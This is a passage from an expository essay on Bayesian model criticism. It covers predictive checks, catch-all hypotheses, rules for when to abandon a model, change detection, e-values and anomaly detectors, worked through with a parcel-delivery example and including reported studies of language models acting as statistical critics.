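p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. The purchasing agent would pick a rate of 20 or 40 per cent at random, simulate 100 parcels, count the late ones and repeat. It would practically never see 70.

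Donald Rubin's version, from 1984, uses the fitted model instead. In this posterior predictive check, the agent simulates replicated data, y_rep, from

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

It then picks a test statistic T, a number that summarizes some aspect of the data, and calculates a p-value, the probability that the replicated data are at least as extreme as the real ones:

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

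If T is the number of late parcels, p is about 1 in 800 million, since nearly all the posterior probability is on 40 per cent. The agent has learned that its model is wrong even though 70 per cent is not among its hypotheses. In 1996 Andrew Gelman and colleagues extended the method to statistics that also depend on the model's parameters, such as the distance between the data and the model's expected values.

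### Using the same data twice

A weakness of the posterior predictive check is that it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. If the agent allows any rate between 0 and 100 per cent, then after 70 late parcels it will settle on a rate near 70 per cent, and its simulations will contain about 70 late parcels. A check on the number of late parcels would therefore pass however many had been late.

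Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, solve this by splitting the data. The agent fits the model to one part, y_obs, and tests it on the other, y_new:

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

They proved that for a broad class of statistics, and with enough data, the resulting p-values are calibrated, meaning that if the model is correct, a p-value below 0.05 occurs about 5 per cent of the time.

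In one demonstration, Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to only 50 observations. When the prior allowed very large coefficients, the model overfitted, meaning that it matched the noise in the data and predicted new cases poorly. The overfitted models passed the posterior predictive check because they matched the data used to fit them, but they failed the holdout check.

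Splitting the data leaves the agent with less for fitting. It also works poorly when observations depend on each other, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses travel times of seismic waves, from which geologists reconstruct what lies underground. As an alternative to splitting, it compares the ordinary posterior with a second one, chosen so that the hypotheses predict well as a blend. If the two disagree, the model is probably misspecified.

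For the earlier agent, which considered rates of 40 and 95 per cent, Bayes' rule puts almost all the weight on 40 per cent. The second method puts about 45 per cent of the weight on the lower rate and 55 per cent on the higher, because that blend predicts 70 late parcels in 100. This disagreement between the methods reveals that neither rate is right. But with rates of 20 and 40 per cent, no blend can predict more than 40 late parcels in 100. Both methods would settle on 40 per cent, so comparing them would miss an error that can be found by simply counting the late parcels.

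### Finding the part that fails

A check is more useful if it shows the agent what to fix. Suppose the agent allows any rate of lateness, and the first 30 of the 100 parcels were punctual and the next 70 were late. The total fits a constant rate of 70 per cent exactly. But at a constant rate, the record should switch between punctual and late about 42 times, with a standard deviation of about 4, and it switched only once. The agent can keep the overall proportion and reject the assumption that the rate stayed the same.

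Different statistics test different assumptions. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes models as sets of modules that an analyst can replace one at a time. For example, the analyst can replace a bell-shaped distribution with a heavier-tailed one if extreme values are too common, or add a module for measurement error if the model treats readings as exact.

It is hard to know which statistics to try. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) offers a set that suits almost any model. It rewrites every random quantity in the model, including the parameters, as a number between 0 and 1 called a u-value. For a delivery time, the u-value is the share of parcels that the model expected to arrive sooner, so a value of 0.99 means a very late parcel. If the model is correct, the u-values in a single random draw from the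 posterior will be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The agent can then look for four kinds of departure:

| What the agent finds | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An extreme u-value | One parcel has a value of 0.99999 | An outlier, or a poor prior if the value belongs to a parameter |
| An uneven spread | Too many values near 0 and 1 | The wrong shape of distribution |
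| Dependence between u-values | Late parcels follow late parcels | Missing structure, such as delays that persist |
| Dependence on an outside variable | Values are higher for foreign parcels | A missing cause, such as customs checks |

The last test could have helped the agent whose model did not include customs. The test requires a record of where each parcel came from, but no hypothesis about why the origin matters.

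A check can still point to the wrong part of the model. Covington and Miller give the example of a model that assumes bell-shaped errors when the real errors include extreme values. The model raises its estimate of the typical error to accommodate them, so the u-value for that estimate comes out close to 1, as if the prior were at fault. In Covington and Miller's experience, the largest departures usually belong to the part that is really wrong. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and a good check narrows down the possible faults without always identifying the real one.

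### Is criticism part of Bayesian reasoning?

Statisticians disagree about what an agent is doing when it rejects its whole model. Gelman and Shalizi think it is doing something that Bayes' rule cannot do. An agent that only follows Bayes' rule is certain that one of its hypotheses is true, whereas a scientist knows that they are all simplifications. Gelman and Shalizi see model checking as falsification in Popper's tradition, in which scientists work out what a model implies, compare this with the data, and change the model if the two conflict.

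Gelman and colleagues modelled how income affects voting in the United States, and at first assumed that it had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that this model fitted the data badly, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Similarly, physicists around 1900 could see from Mercury's orbit and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had problems before anyone had a replacement.

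Other Bayesians would criticise models using only Bayesian methods. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, wrote that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, someone willing to consider other models should add them to the list and recalculate the posterior. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) likewise counts the need for an alternative hypothesis as an advantage of Bayesian testing. An agent that can't name an alternative could still reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else".

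But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent must specify how probable the data are under the catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Suppose it gives the catch-all a prior probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between late-parcel rates of 20 and 40 per cent. If 70 of 100 parcels then arrive late, the updated probabilities depend on how the agent defines the catch-all.

| Meaning of "something else" | Odds against the 40 per cent hypothesis | Forecast for the next parcel |
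|---|---|---|
| Some other constant rate, with all rates equally likely | 220,000 to 1 | 70% late |
| Every sequence of late and punctual parcels is equally likely | 500 to 1 | 50% late |
| Anything not yet thought of | Cannot be calculated | None |

The first version works very well. It resembles a test of general laws that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that his alternative to "this always happens" was that it happens at some unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. Every possible number of occurrences then has the same probability, so the alternative has a definite likelihood.

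But this catch-all covers only rates. It would give the same answer if the 30 punctual parcels had all come first, so it would not detect a change of supplier. The second version could not detect it either, because it predicts even odds for every parcel regardless of earlier ones. The agent would need the third version, which has no likelihood.

Researchers face this problem in practice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines several theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, considers adding an "Unknown Theory X". It reports no good way to decide how probable the unknown theory is or what it predicts, and warns that its results reflect only current theories. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) avoids part of the difficulty by adding many narrow catch-all hypotheses. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry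 (a proposed extension of particle physics) or a related theory could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other new theory explains it. These hypotheses compete with supersymmetry to explain the known evidence, but they don't predict the result of the next experiment.

Gelman and Shalizi add that a catch-all would change the posterior a great deal. In the parcel example, the catch-all's probability does rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100, but the agent needs that change. The more serious objection is that the size of the change depends on a likelihood that someone had to make up.

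The other way to keep using Bayes' rule is to start with a much larger list of hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the extreme version, a universal prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could work out. No computer can calculate that prior exactly, so a real agent would have to leave some hypotheses out. Gelman and Shalizi also favor expanding models, but think that a prior covering everything compatible with present knowledge would be unusable. A longer list can also make predictions worse. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the list contained 51 kinds of curve, and the additional curves hurt the predictions because they all shared the same mistake about noise.

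Falsification has a similar weakness. A predictive check needs no rival hypothesis, but it needs a test statistic, and the choice of statistic reflects a guess about what might be wrong. An agent that counted late parcels but ignored their order would not notice that the supplier had changed. If it chose its statistic after seeing the data, it could reject any model, just as someone can invent a rigged coin to fit any sequence of flips. It should choose its statistics in advance or allow for how many it could have tried.

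The two approaches work well together. If the agent can easily describe a wider family of hypotheses, such as all possible rates, it should include that family from the start and update by Bayes' rule. It should use checks to look for patterns in the data that no hypothesis in the family explains. When a check fails badly enough, the agent can write down a new model and use Bayes' rule to compare it with the old one, preferably on data that did not suggest the new model.

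### Can language models do the criticism?

Choosing test statistics and thinking up replacements used to require an expert. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to choose the statistics. Given a description of the data and the code of a statistical model, GPT-4 Turbo wrote test statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary software then calculated the p-values from simulated data and tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

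This division of labour limited the language model's mistakes. In one test, Li and colleagues built a model of radon levels in houses that left out which floor each reading came from, and added two irrelevant variables to the data. When a language model criticised the radon model just by looking at the predictions and the data, the revisions often added every available variable. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms. Five passed the significance test, and four of those correctly identified the missing floor variable. On real datasets, a second language model used CriticAL's criticisms to revise models written by people. The revised model was better by more than two standard errors in 82 per cent of cases.

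Researchers have since put such critics inside larger systems. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), agents run psychology experiments on people recruited online. A critic agent proposes eight test statistics to show where the best current theory differs from the human data. A theorist agent receives the statistics that show a significant difference and proposes new theories.

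The statistical programs that language models write also need this criticism. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write such programs from neutral descriptions. Between 15 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran were misspecified. Ordinary software tests found none of these errors, because the programs ran without problems.

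Xu and colleagues also tested automatic checks on 200 programs with known errors. Predictive checks and related diagnostics detected errors in 62 per cent of them, and in 78 per cent when the software could also compare the program with a small library of standard models. About 2 per cent of correct programs also failed the checks. For the errors that the full set of checks detected, a simple rule identified the right type of error 61 per cent of the time and included it in its top two candidates 77 per cent of the time.

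Seven of the more capable language models fixed 84 per cent of their misspecified programs when they saw the results of the checks, compared with 71 per cent after a review by another language model and 46 per cent with no specific feedback. When the models learned only that their program had passed its software tests, they fixed 36 per cent, fewer than with no specific feedback.

A separate critic may not be necessary. In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) gave a coding agent only the fitting software's warnings and a score for how well its model predicted hidden data. In one task, about 6 per cent of the training points were extreme outliers. The agent started with a straight line and ordinary noise, then switched to a curve with a separate component for outliers, and estimated their share at about 6 per cent.

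But Dürr's agent used the same hidden data to judge every revision, which brings back the double use of data. On one dataset, its final model scored slightly better than the process that generated the data, which can only be luck. On another, it added a bend that did not exist. An agent that revises its model many times needs fresh data for the final check.

Newer language models find more real faults but still raise many false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor that worked backwards. GPT-6 Astra could request predictions but not see the code, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the reports that could be tested failed a check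 fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15 per cent of the testable reports described something that was not in the prediction model. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which three kinds to look for.

Language models therefore seem good enough to propose criticisms, as long as something else tests those criticisms. Standard checks may not need a language model. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) took 17 properties of sound models from a popular textbook, turned some of them into automatic tests, and ran those tests on 59 models.

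It is harder to judge whether an AI system can come up with a replacement model. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of misspecification in physics, says that human effort usually limits the search for alternative models and that language models can produce many of them quickly. However, it doubts that current systems have the "taste" to know which are worth pursuing. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. Dürr's agent added an outlier component that nobody had suggested to it, but this is a standard tool it could have learned in training.

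Any critic that looks only at predictions will miss some errors. Xu and colleagues point out that two models can predict the same data but assume different causes. If all foreign parcels pass through both customs and a distant warehouse, a model in which customs causes the delays and one in which the warehouse does will forecast the same delays. The agent will find out which model is right only if it can get a parcel that goes through one place and not the other.

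## How much surprise should trigger a change of model?

When a predictive check fails, the agent's model is probably wrong, but the agent still has to decide how bad a failure must be before it changes its model. If the threshold is too low, it will discard good models whenever something unlikely happens, and if it is too high, it will keep making decisions with a bad one. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for setting this threshold.

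### A threshold on probability

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule in normal times but may change its whole outlook after a shock. The paper's example is an investor whose economic model assigned a very small probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, the investor may decide that the model was wrong from the start and look for another.

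Ortoleva calls this the Hypothesis Testing model. The agent has several theories, each of which assigns probabilities to events. It also has a "prior over priors", which measures how plausible each theory is, and a threshold ε between 0 and 1. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent adopts the most plausible theory and acts as if it were true.
2. When news arrives, the agent works out how probable the news was under that theory.
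3. If the probability is above ε, the agent keeps the theory and updates it by Bayes' rule.
4. If the probability is ε or lower, the agent returns to its prior over priors, updates that by Bayes' rule, and adopts whichever theory is now the most plausible.

Suppose the purchasing agent sets ε at 0.05 and its two theories are the usual service and the slower one, which gave the missing parcel probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5. Because 0.02 is below the threshold, the agent reconsiders. Whether it then switches theories depends on its prior over priors, the plausibility it originally gave each theory. If it gave the usual service 0.9, the update lowers this to 0.26 and the agent switches. If it started at 0.99, as in the first parcel calculation, the usual service still has 0.80 and the agent keeps it.

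The rule also covers events to which the agent's theory gave probability zero. Bayes' rule is undefined for these, because it would require dividing by zero. If ε is 0, the agent follows Bayes' rule except after such an event, when it switches to a theory that gave the event a probability above zero.

The rule's weakness is that it depends only on how improbable the news was. Every long sequence of coin flips is improbable, so an agent that applied the rule to whole sequences would reconsider its model after each one. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, points out that even when ε is small, it may be certain that some event with probability below ε will occur. Weinstein adds that Ortoleva's theorem allows ε to be arbitrarily close to 1, and that a suitable prior over priors can reproduce almost any pattern of belief change. Ortoleva's model therefore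 gives little guidance on where to set the threshold.

### What it costs to break Bayes' rule

An agent that replaces its model in this way can violate Bayes' rule. The usual objection is that the agent is then open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Weinstein agrees, but shows that the loss is small if the agent rarely changes models.

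Weinstein gives examples of why an agent might want to break Bayes' rule. If the agent is certain that a coin is fair, the rule requires it to expect heads with probability 0.5 even after 100 heads in a row. It could allow for biased coins from the start, but if heads and tails then alternated perfectly, it would conclude that the coin was fair and miss the pattern. To remain Bayesian, it would have to list in advance every pattern that could change its mind. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the game.

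Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair, but will decide that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time if the first three flips are heads. A bookmaker who knows this can make a Dutch book from three bets, each of which the agent considers fair when accepting it.

| Bet | When the agent accepts it | First three not all heads | Three heads, then heads | Three heads, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first three flips will be heads | Before the first flip | −$5 | +$35 | +$35 |
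| If they are, the fourth will be tails | Before the first flip | $0 | −$50 | +$50 |
| The fourth flip will be heads | After three heads | $0 | +$10 | −$90 |
| **Total** | | **−$5** | **−$5** | **−$5** |

The agent loses money because it bets on the fourth flip twice, in opposite directions, and its beliefs change between the bets. But the chance of three heads in a row was only one in eight. If the agent needed ten heads in a row to change its mind, similar bets would cost it about 4 cents.

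Weinstein proves a general limit:

sure loss ≤ α × M

Here α is the probability, according to the agent's original beliefs, that it will ever change models in a non-Bayesian way, and M is the most it can win or lose on bets made after such a change. If α is 5 per cent and M is $100, no set of bets can guarantee that the agent loses more than $5.

The limit depends on α, the total probability of all the ways the agent might change models. An agent that finds something remarkable in every sequence has an α of 1, and the limit no longer protects it. Weinstein's solution is to give the agent a budget for this total. When the agent notices a suspicious pattern, it decides which future observations would make it give up its model, and subtracts their probability from the budget. For example, after six flips that alternate between heads and tails, the agent might decide to give up the fair-coin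 model if the next ten alternate too. A fair coin would do that once in 1,024 tries, so the plan uses about 0.1 percentage points of a 5-point budget.

This limits only the loss from inconsistency, and the agent could lose much more by switching to a bad model. An outside observer may also find it hard to tell whether an agent has broken Bayes' rule. Molavi (2025) finds in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that many rules that seem non-Bayesian lead to the same behaviour as Bayesian updating from misspecified beliefs.

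### Waiting for a better rival

An agent can avoid the problem of improbable sequences by comparing its model with another one. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes an agent that uses one model at a time but tracks how well a rival model would have predicted the same data. It switches when the Bayes factor in favour of the rival model rises above a threshold T > 1, and switches back only if that Bayes factor falls below 1/T.

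Ba shows that an agent can keep a wrong model forever, even when the alternative is the true one, if the agent's actions affect what it observes.

In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Sales average (effort + talent) × demand, and effort costs effort × (effort + 0.5). The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist is sure of their own talent, perhaps wrongly, and uses sales to estimate demand.

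An overconfident artist, who believes their talent is 2 when it is 1, finds the sales disappointing. They blame weak demand and make less effort, until they make none. With no effort and a true demand of 2, sales average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The artist, who now believes demand is 1, expects the same average, (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. If demand were that low, making no effort would be the best choice. The artist is wrong about both talent and demand, but no other model can predict the sales any better.

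An underconfident artist, who believes their talent is 0, cannot settle down like this. An effort of 1 produces sales of 4, so the artist concludes that demand is 4 and raises their effort to 2. Sales rise to 6, which implies a demand of only 3, so the artist returns to an effort of 1. No level of demand fits both results. Evidence against the artist's model keeps growing, so they will eventually abandon the model, however high their threshold for doing so.

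Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival only if it meets two conditions. First, the model can lead the agent to settle on actions whose results it predicts perfectly, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Second, the agent assigned a prior probability of at least 1/T to the parameter values that make those predictions.

The minimum prior is needed because a model with many possible parameter values divides its probability among them. Suppose the overconfident artist assigned a prior probability of only 2 per cent to a demand of 1. In the long run, a rival model that had made the same successful predictions from the start would be ahead by a factor of about 50. The artist would switch with a threshold of 20, but might keep the wrong model forever with a threshold of 100.

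A low threshold makes a wrong model easier to abandon, but Ba notes that noisy data can then also drive the agent away from a correct model and leave it stuck with a wrong one. An agent that considers more rival models needs a higher threshold. According to *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, an agent that considers unlimited alternatives can abandon even the true model, because one of the alternatives may fit the past data by luck.

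The earlier version also describes investors who are too pessimistic about the stock market. They stay out of it and never see the evidence that would correct them, whereas investors who are too optimistic trade and learn. A purchasing agent that wrongly thinks a supplier is unreliable, and so never orders from it, has the same problem as the pessimists. No surprise threshold will correct the agent's belief, because it will never be surprised unless it places a trial order.

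Even if two models predict the data equally well, the evidence can favour one of them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker whose career has stalled. The worker may have no ability, or may have ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. Bayesian updating comes to favour the first explanation because it requires one coincidence and the second requires two. Jin shows that an agent using Ba's rule also settles on the model that does better when judged by how many coincidences it needs and how exactly each must hold, though that model may not be the true one.

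### When every model rules out the observation

Sometimes an agent sees something that none of its current models allows. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies this problem for agents with causal models, which describe how actions and events affect each other.

In one of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a governor in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, people would hunt cobras and there would be fewer of them. Instead, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, some escaped, and the number increased. The example leaves out chance, so the governor's model gave the increase a probability of zero.

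A conditional probability system handles such cases by providing a fallback belief for every set of models that the evidence might leave possible. Once the increase in cobras rules out the governor's model, the governor adopts the fallback belief for the models that could explain it. These include one in which people breed cobras, so the governor withdraws the bounty. The fallback beliefs must agree with Bayes' rule wherever Bayes' rule applies.

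Halpern and colleagues stress that the governor need not know these fallback beliefs beforehand. The beliefs are an analyst's description of how the governor would react. Someone building an AI agent has a harder job, because the agent needs a way to come up with the breeding model.

An agent that changes its model only after seeing something the model says is impossible may also wait forever. In another of their examples, a tribe believes the sun rises only because they pray before dawn. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen anything that contradicts the belief.

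Chance can also prevent results from contradicting a wrong model. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and each pays out half the time. The agent considers only two models, one in which right pays 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and one with the figures reversed. Any single result is possible under both. If the agent keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, which fits the model in which left is better, so it switches to left. It wins half the time there too, which fits the model in which right is better, so it switches back. Halpern and colleagues show that this will continue forever. If the agent also compared its models with a rival in which both sides pay half the time, the evidence for that rival would grow without limit.

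They also describe an agent that knows it may be missing something. For each action, it guesses the probability ξ of seeing something it cannot explain, and it has a general guess v* of how much such a discovery would be worth. The value of an action is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × the value according to its current models

Suppose a trial order with a new supplier seems to be worth $6, but the agent sees a 20 per cent chance that an unforeseen discovery would make it worth $20 instead. The trial is then worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 6 = $8.80. The agent will stay with its usual supplier if an order there is worth $10, but will try the new one if the usual supplier gets worse and its orders are worth only $8. This agent therefore explores only when its familiar options are poor.

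### Has the world changed?

The agent's old model may have been right until recently. Let p be the probability, before the latest observation, that the world has just changed. Let P₀ be the probability of the observation if nothing has changed, and P₁ its probability if something has. By Bayes' rule,

P(change) = p × P₁ / (p × P₁ + (1 − p) × P₀)

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p) × P₀ gives

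P(change) = mS / (1 + mS)

where m = p / (1 − p) is the prior odds of a change and S = P₁ / P₀ is the Bayes factor for the changed process. This is the weight on starting again in the set-up that Modirshanechi and colleagues analyse, and S is known as the Bayes factor surprise.

Suppose 2 per cent of parcels are late under the usual service and 80 per cent would be late after a change, so S is 40 for a late parcel. With a 1 per cent prior chance of a change, m is 1/99, and one late parcel raises the probability of a change to 29 per cent. If the change would last, a second late parcel multiplies the odds by 40 again and raises the probability to 94 per cent. These probabilities depend heavily on how often such changes happen.

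| Prior chance of a change | After one late parcel | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 62% | 98% |
| 1% | 29% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 82% | 99% | 99.99% |

Punctual parcels count as evidence too. Each one has a probability of 0.98 under the usual service and 0.2 after a change, so S is about 0.2. If a punctual parcel follows the first late one, the probability of a change falls from 29 per cent to 8 per cent. A one-off bad reading would produce the same pattern, because it would not affect the next parcel.

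If S is 1, even a very rare event is no evidence for or against a change. Suppose a bridge collapse delays one parcel in 10,000, whichever service the supplier uses. Such a delay has 13 bits of surprisal under the usual service, far more than an ordinary late parcel, but the probability of a change stays at 1 per cent.

To calculate S, the agent has to specify what it would expect after a change, and a vague answer can reverse the result. Lovric (2025) proves in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that, for measurements with normally distributed errors of known size, the Bayes factor for any result statistically significant at the 5 per cent level can favour either a change or no change, depending on the assumptions about the size of the effect.

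An agent should decide how large a change is realistic before it looks at the data, because that assumption can determine whether the data favour a change. Suppose the average delivery time over a month is 2.5 standard errors above the old average. If the agent expects a typical change to move the average by about one standard error, the Bayes factor is 3.4 in favour of a change. If it expects a typical change to be 100 times larger, the Bayes factor is 4.4 against a change, because such a change would rarely produce a shift this small.

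### Noise and the cost of waiting

Researchers who study learning distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is noise the agent already knows about, such as a steady 2 per cent of parcels arriving late. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the world may have changed, so the agent can no longer trust its old estimates.

With known noise, the agent should average each observation with many earlier ones and barely adjust its beliefs, but after a change it should give the old observations little weight. Known noise also makes changes harder to detect. If 40 per cent of parcels were late under the usual service, a late parcel would have an S of only 2. The agent would then need 11 late parcels in a row to become as confident of a change as it was after two in the less noisy case.

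The agent also has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. The table shows how three rules would perform if 2 per cent of parcels were late before a change and 80 per cent afterwards.

| The agent raises an alarm after | Average number of parcels until a false alarm | Average number of parcels to detect a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One late parcel | 50 | 1.3 |
| Two late in a row | 2,550 | 2.8 |
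| Three late in a row | About 128,000 | 4.8 |

Waiting for one more late parcel delays detection by only one or two parcels and makes false alarms about 50 times rarer. Noise makes this trade-off much worse. If 40 per cent of parcels were late before the change, the agent would have to wait for eight late parcels in a row to limit false alarms to about one in 2,500 parcels. It would then take about 25 parcels on average to notice a real change.

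The best threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose leaving a good supplier would cost the agent $100 and staying with a slow one would cost $400. The expected losses are equal when the probability of a change is 100 / (100 + 400) = 20 per cent. With a 1 per cent prior, one late parcel would justify leaving. If the costs were reversed, the agent should leave only when the probability passes 80 per cent, which would take two late parcels.

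### How people detect change

People adjust too little for noise and for how often the world changes. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025), 30 people in a brain scanner watched series of ten red or blue balls. At first, the balls came from a mostly red collection. Before each ball, the source could switch to a mostly blue collection for the rest of the series. Participants knew the probability of a switch (1, 5 or 10 per cent) and how different the collections were, from 60:40 to 90:10. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

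Participants overreacted most when the signals were noisy and changes were rare, and underreacted most when the signals were precise and changes were common. Wang and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allowed for people misjudging both the chance of a switch and the strength of the signals. On average, participants treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as 3.7 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as 6.5 per cent. With the 60:40 collections, a blue ball should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, but participants multiplied them by about 2. With the 90:10 collections, they multiplied the odds by about 3.5 when they should have multiplied them by 9.

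Those averages imply large errors after just one ball.

| Situation when the first ball is blue | Probability of a switch by Bayes' rule | Estimate by a person with the average distortions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a switch, 60:40 collections | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10% chance of a switch, 90:10 collections | 50% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to "system neglect", an earlier hypothesis that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. According to the journal *eLife*'s assessment of the study, other habits could produce a similar pattern, such as pulling every estimate towards the average setting in the experiment.

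An AI agent with a fixed rule, such as "change the model after two late parcels", would make the same two mistakes. It would overreact to a supplier whose parcels are often late, and underreact to a normally punctual supplier in a market where services often change. It would also have to estimate the noise and the rate of change, both of which the participants knew.

### Checking after every observation

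An agent that checks its model after every observation has many chances to reject it by mistake. An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only for a single check planned in advance. If the agent repeats a 5 per cent test after each observation and stops at the first significant result, it will almost certainly reject the model eventually, even if the model is correct.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One way to understand it is as the money left from a $1 bet against that hypothesis. Suppose each late parcel multiplies the agent's money by 40 and each punctual one multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.204. These are the values of S from the parcel example. If the usual service continues, the average multiplier is

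0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.204 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and no plan for when to stop can raise the agent's average result above $1. If the agent plans to stop as soon as it has $20, it will reach $20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise its average would exceed $1. More generally, the chance that the e-value ever reaches T is at most 1/T. This is Ville's inequality, which Ba uses to prove that a model can survive. The agent can check after every parcel, for as long as it likes, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1/T.

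In a paper on choosing between statistical models, Van Der Pas and Grünwald note that Bayes factors have this property when the hypothesis under test has no unknown parameters, but that standard significance tests lack it.

E-values also connect Ba's rule with Weinstein's limit. If the agent changes models only when the Bayes factor for a single rival model reaches 20, then under its original beliefs it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever changing. If it also risks no more than $100 after a change, its sure loss is at most $5. With ten rivals, it would need a threshold of 200 for the same guarantee.

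A single bet is a poor way to detect a change that comes after a run of punctual parcels. Ten punctual parcels would shrink the agent's $1 to about one eight-millionth of a dollar, and it would take several late parcels to recover the loss. The agent can instead start a new bet before each parcel, using 1 per cent of the money it has not yet staked. If two late parcels follow ten punctual ones, its total rises to about $19.50, just short of the threshold, and a third late parcel raises it to about $745. The false alarm limit still holds because every bet is fair. But later bets are smaller, so after 1,000 punctual parcels the agent would need five late ones in a row to reach the threshold.

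Some designers set the threshold much higher. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes an artificial agent that commits to one model when the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour passes 16, which makes that model at least e^16, or about 8.9 million, times as probable as any alternative. If the agent started with even odds, five late parcels in a row would be enough. According to the paper, the agent could still commit to a model too early, though rarely. The paper leaves open how the agent should find the alternative models.

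## How can an agent tell a wrong model from a wrong observation?

The thresholds for changing a model mostly depend on the observations being correct. In the parcel example, two late parcels raised the probability of a slower service to 94 per cent, but that figure holds only if the parcels were actually late. If the tracking tool had failed, the agent would give up a good model because of a false reading. An automatic alarm can't show whether the model or the observation is wrong, only that something is unusual.

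### What anomaly detectors miss

An anomaly detector scores each observation for how unusual it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

| Approach | What raises the alarm | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Density or distance scores | The observation is rare, or far from past data | Flags harmless rarities and misses faults that produce ordinary-looking readings |
| Out-of-distribution detection with a classifier | The classifier is unsure, or its internal features look unfamiliar | Flags ambiguous but familiar inputs and misses new things that resemble old ones |
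| Residual monitoring | The observation differs from a model's prediction | Flags the prediction model's own mistakes and misses faults too small to pass the threshold |

Density scores share the weakness of surprisal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 for normal data and the other on 2 for abnormal data. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the normal curve, so the density of normal data alone cannot separate them, even though a reading of 2 is 7.4 times as probable under the abnormal curve as under the normal one and a reading of −2 is about 400 times less probable.

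Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Many methods use a classifier trained for another task, which may not have learned the relevant differences. When Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a distance score based on its features barely separated dogs from the familiar images. The score's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dog image as more abnormal than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

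Larger models do better, but the problem remains. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that were in a standard image dataset but belonged to none of its thousand categories. With thresholds set for a 95 per cent true positive rate, every combination of classifier and detector they tried had a false positive rate of at least 51 per cent.

Residual monitoring suits agents better because it takes their actions into account. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated spacecraft landing. The best detector almost always recognised noisy sensors (AUROC 0.999). When the main engine began to respond differently, the best detector's AUROC was only 0.636.

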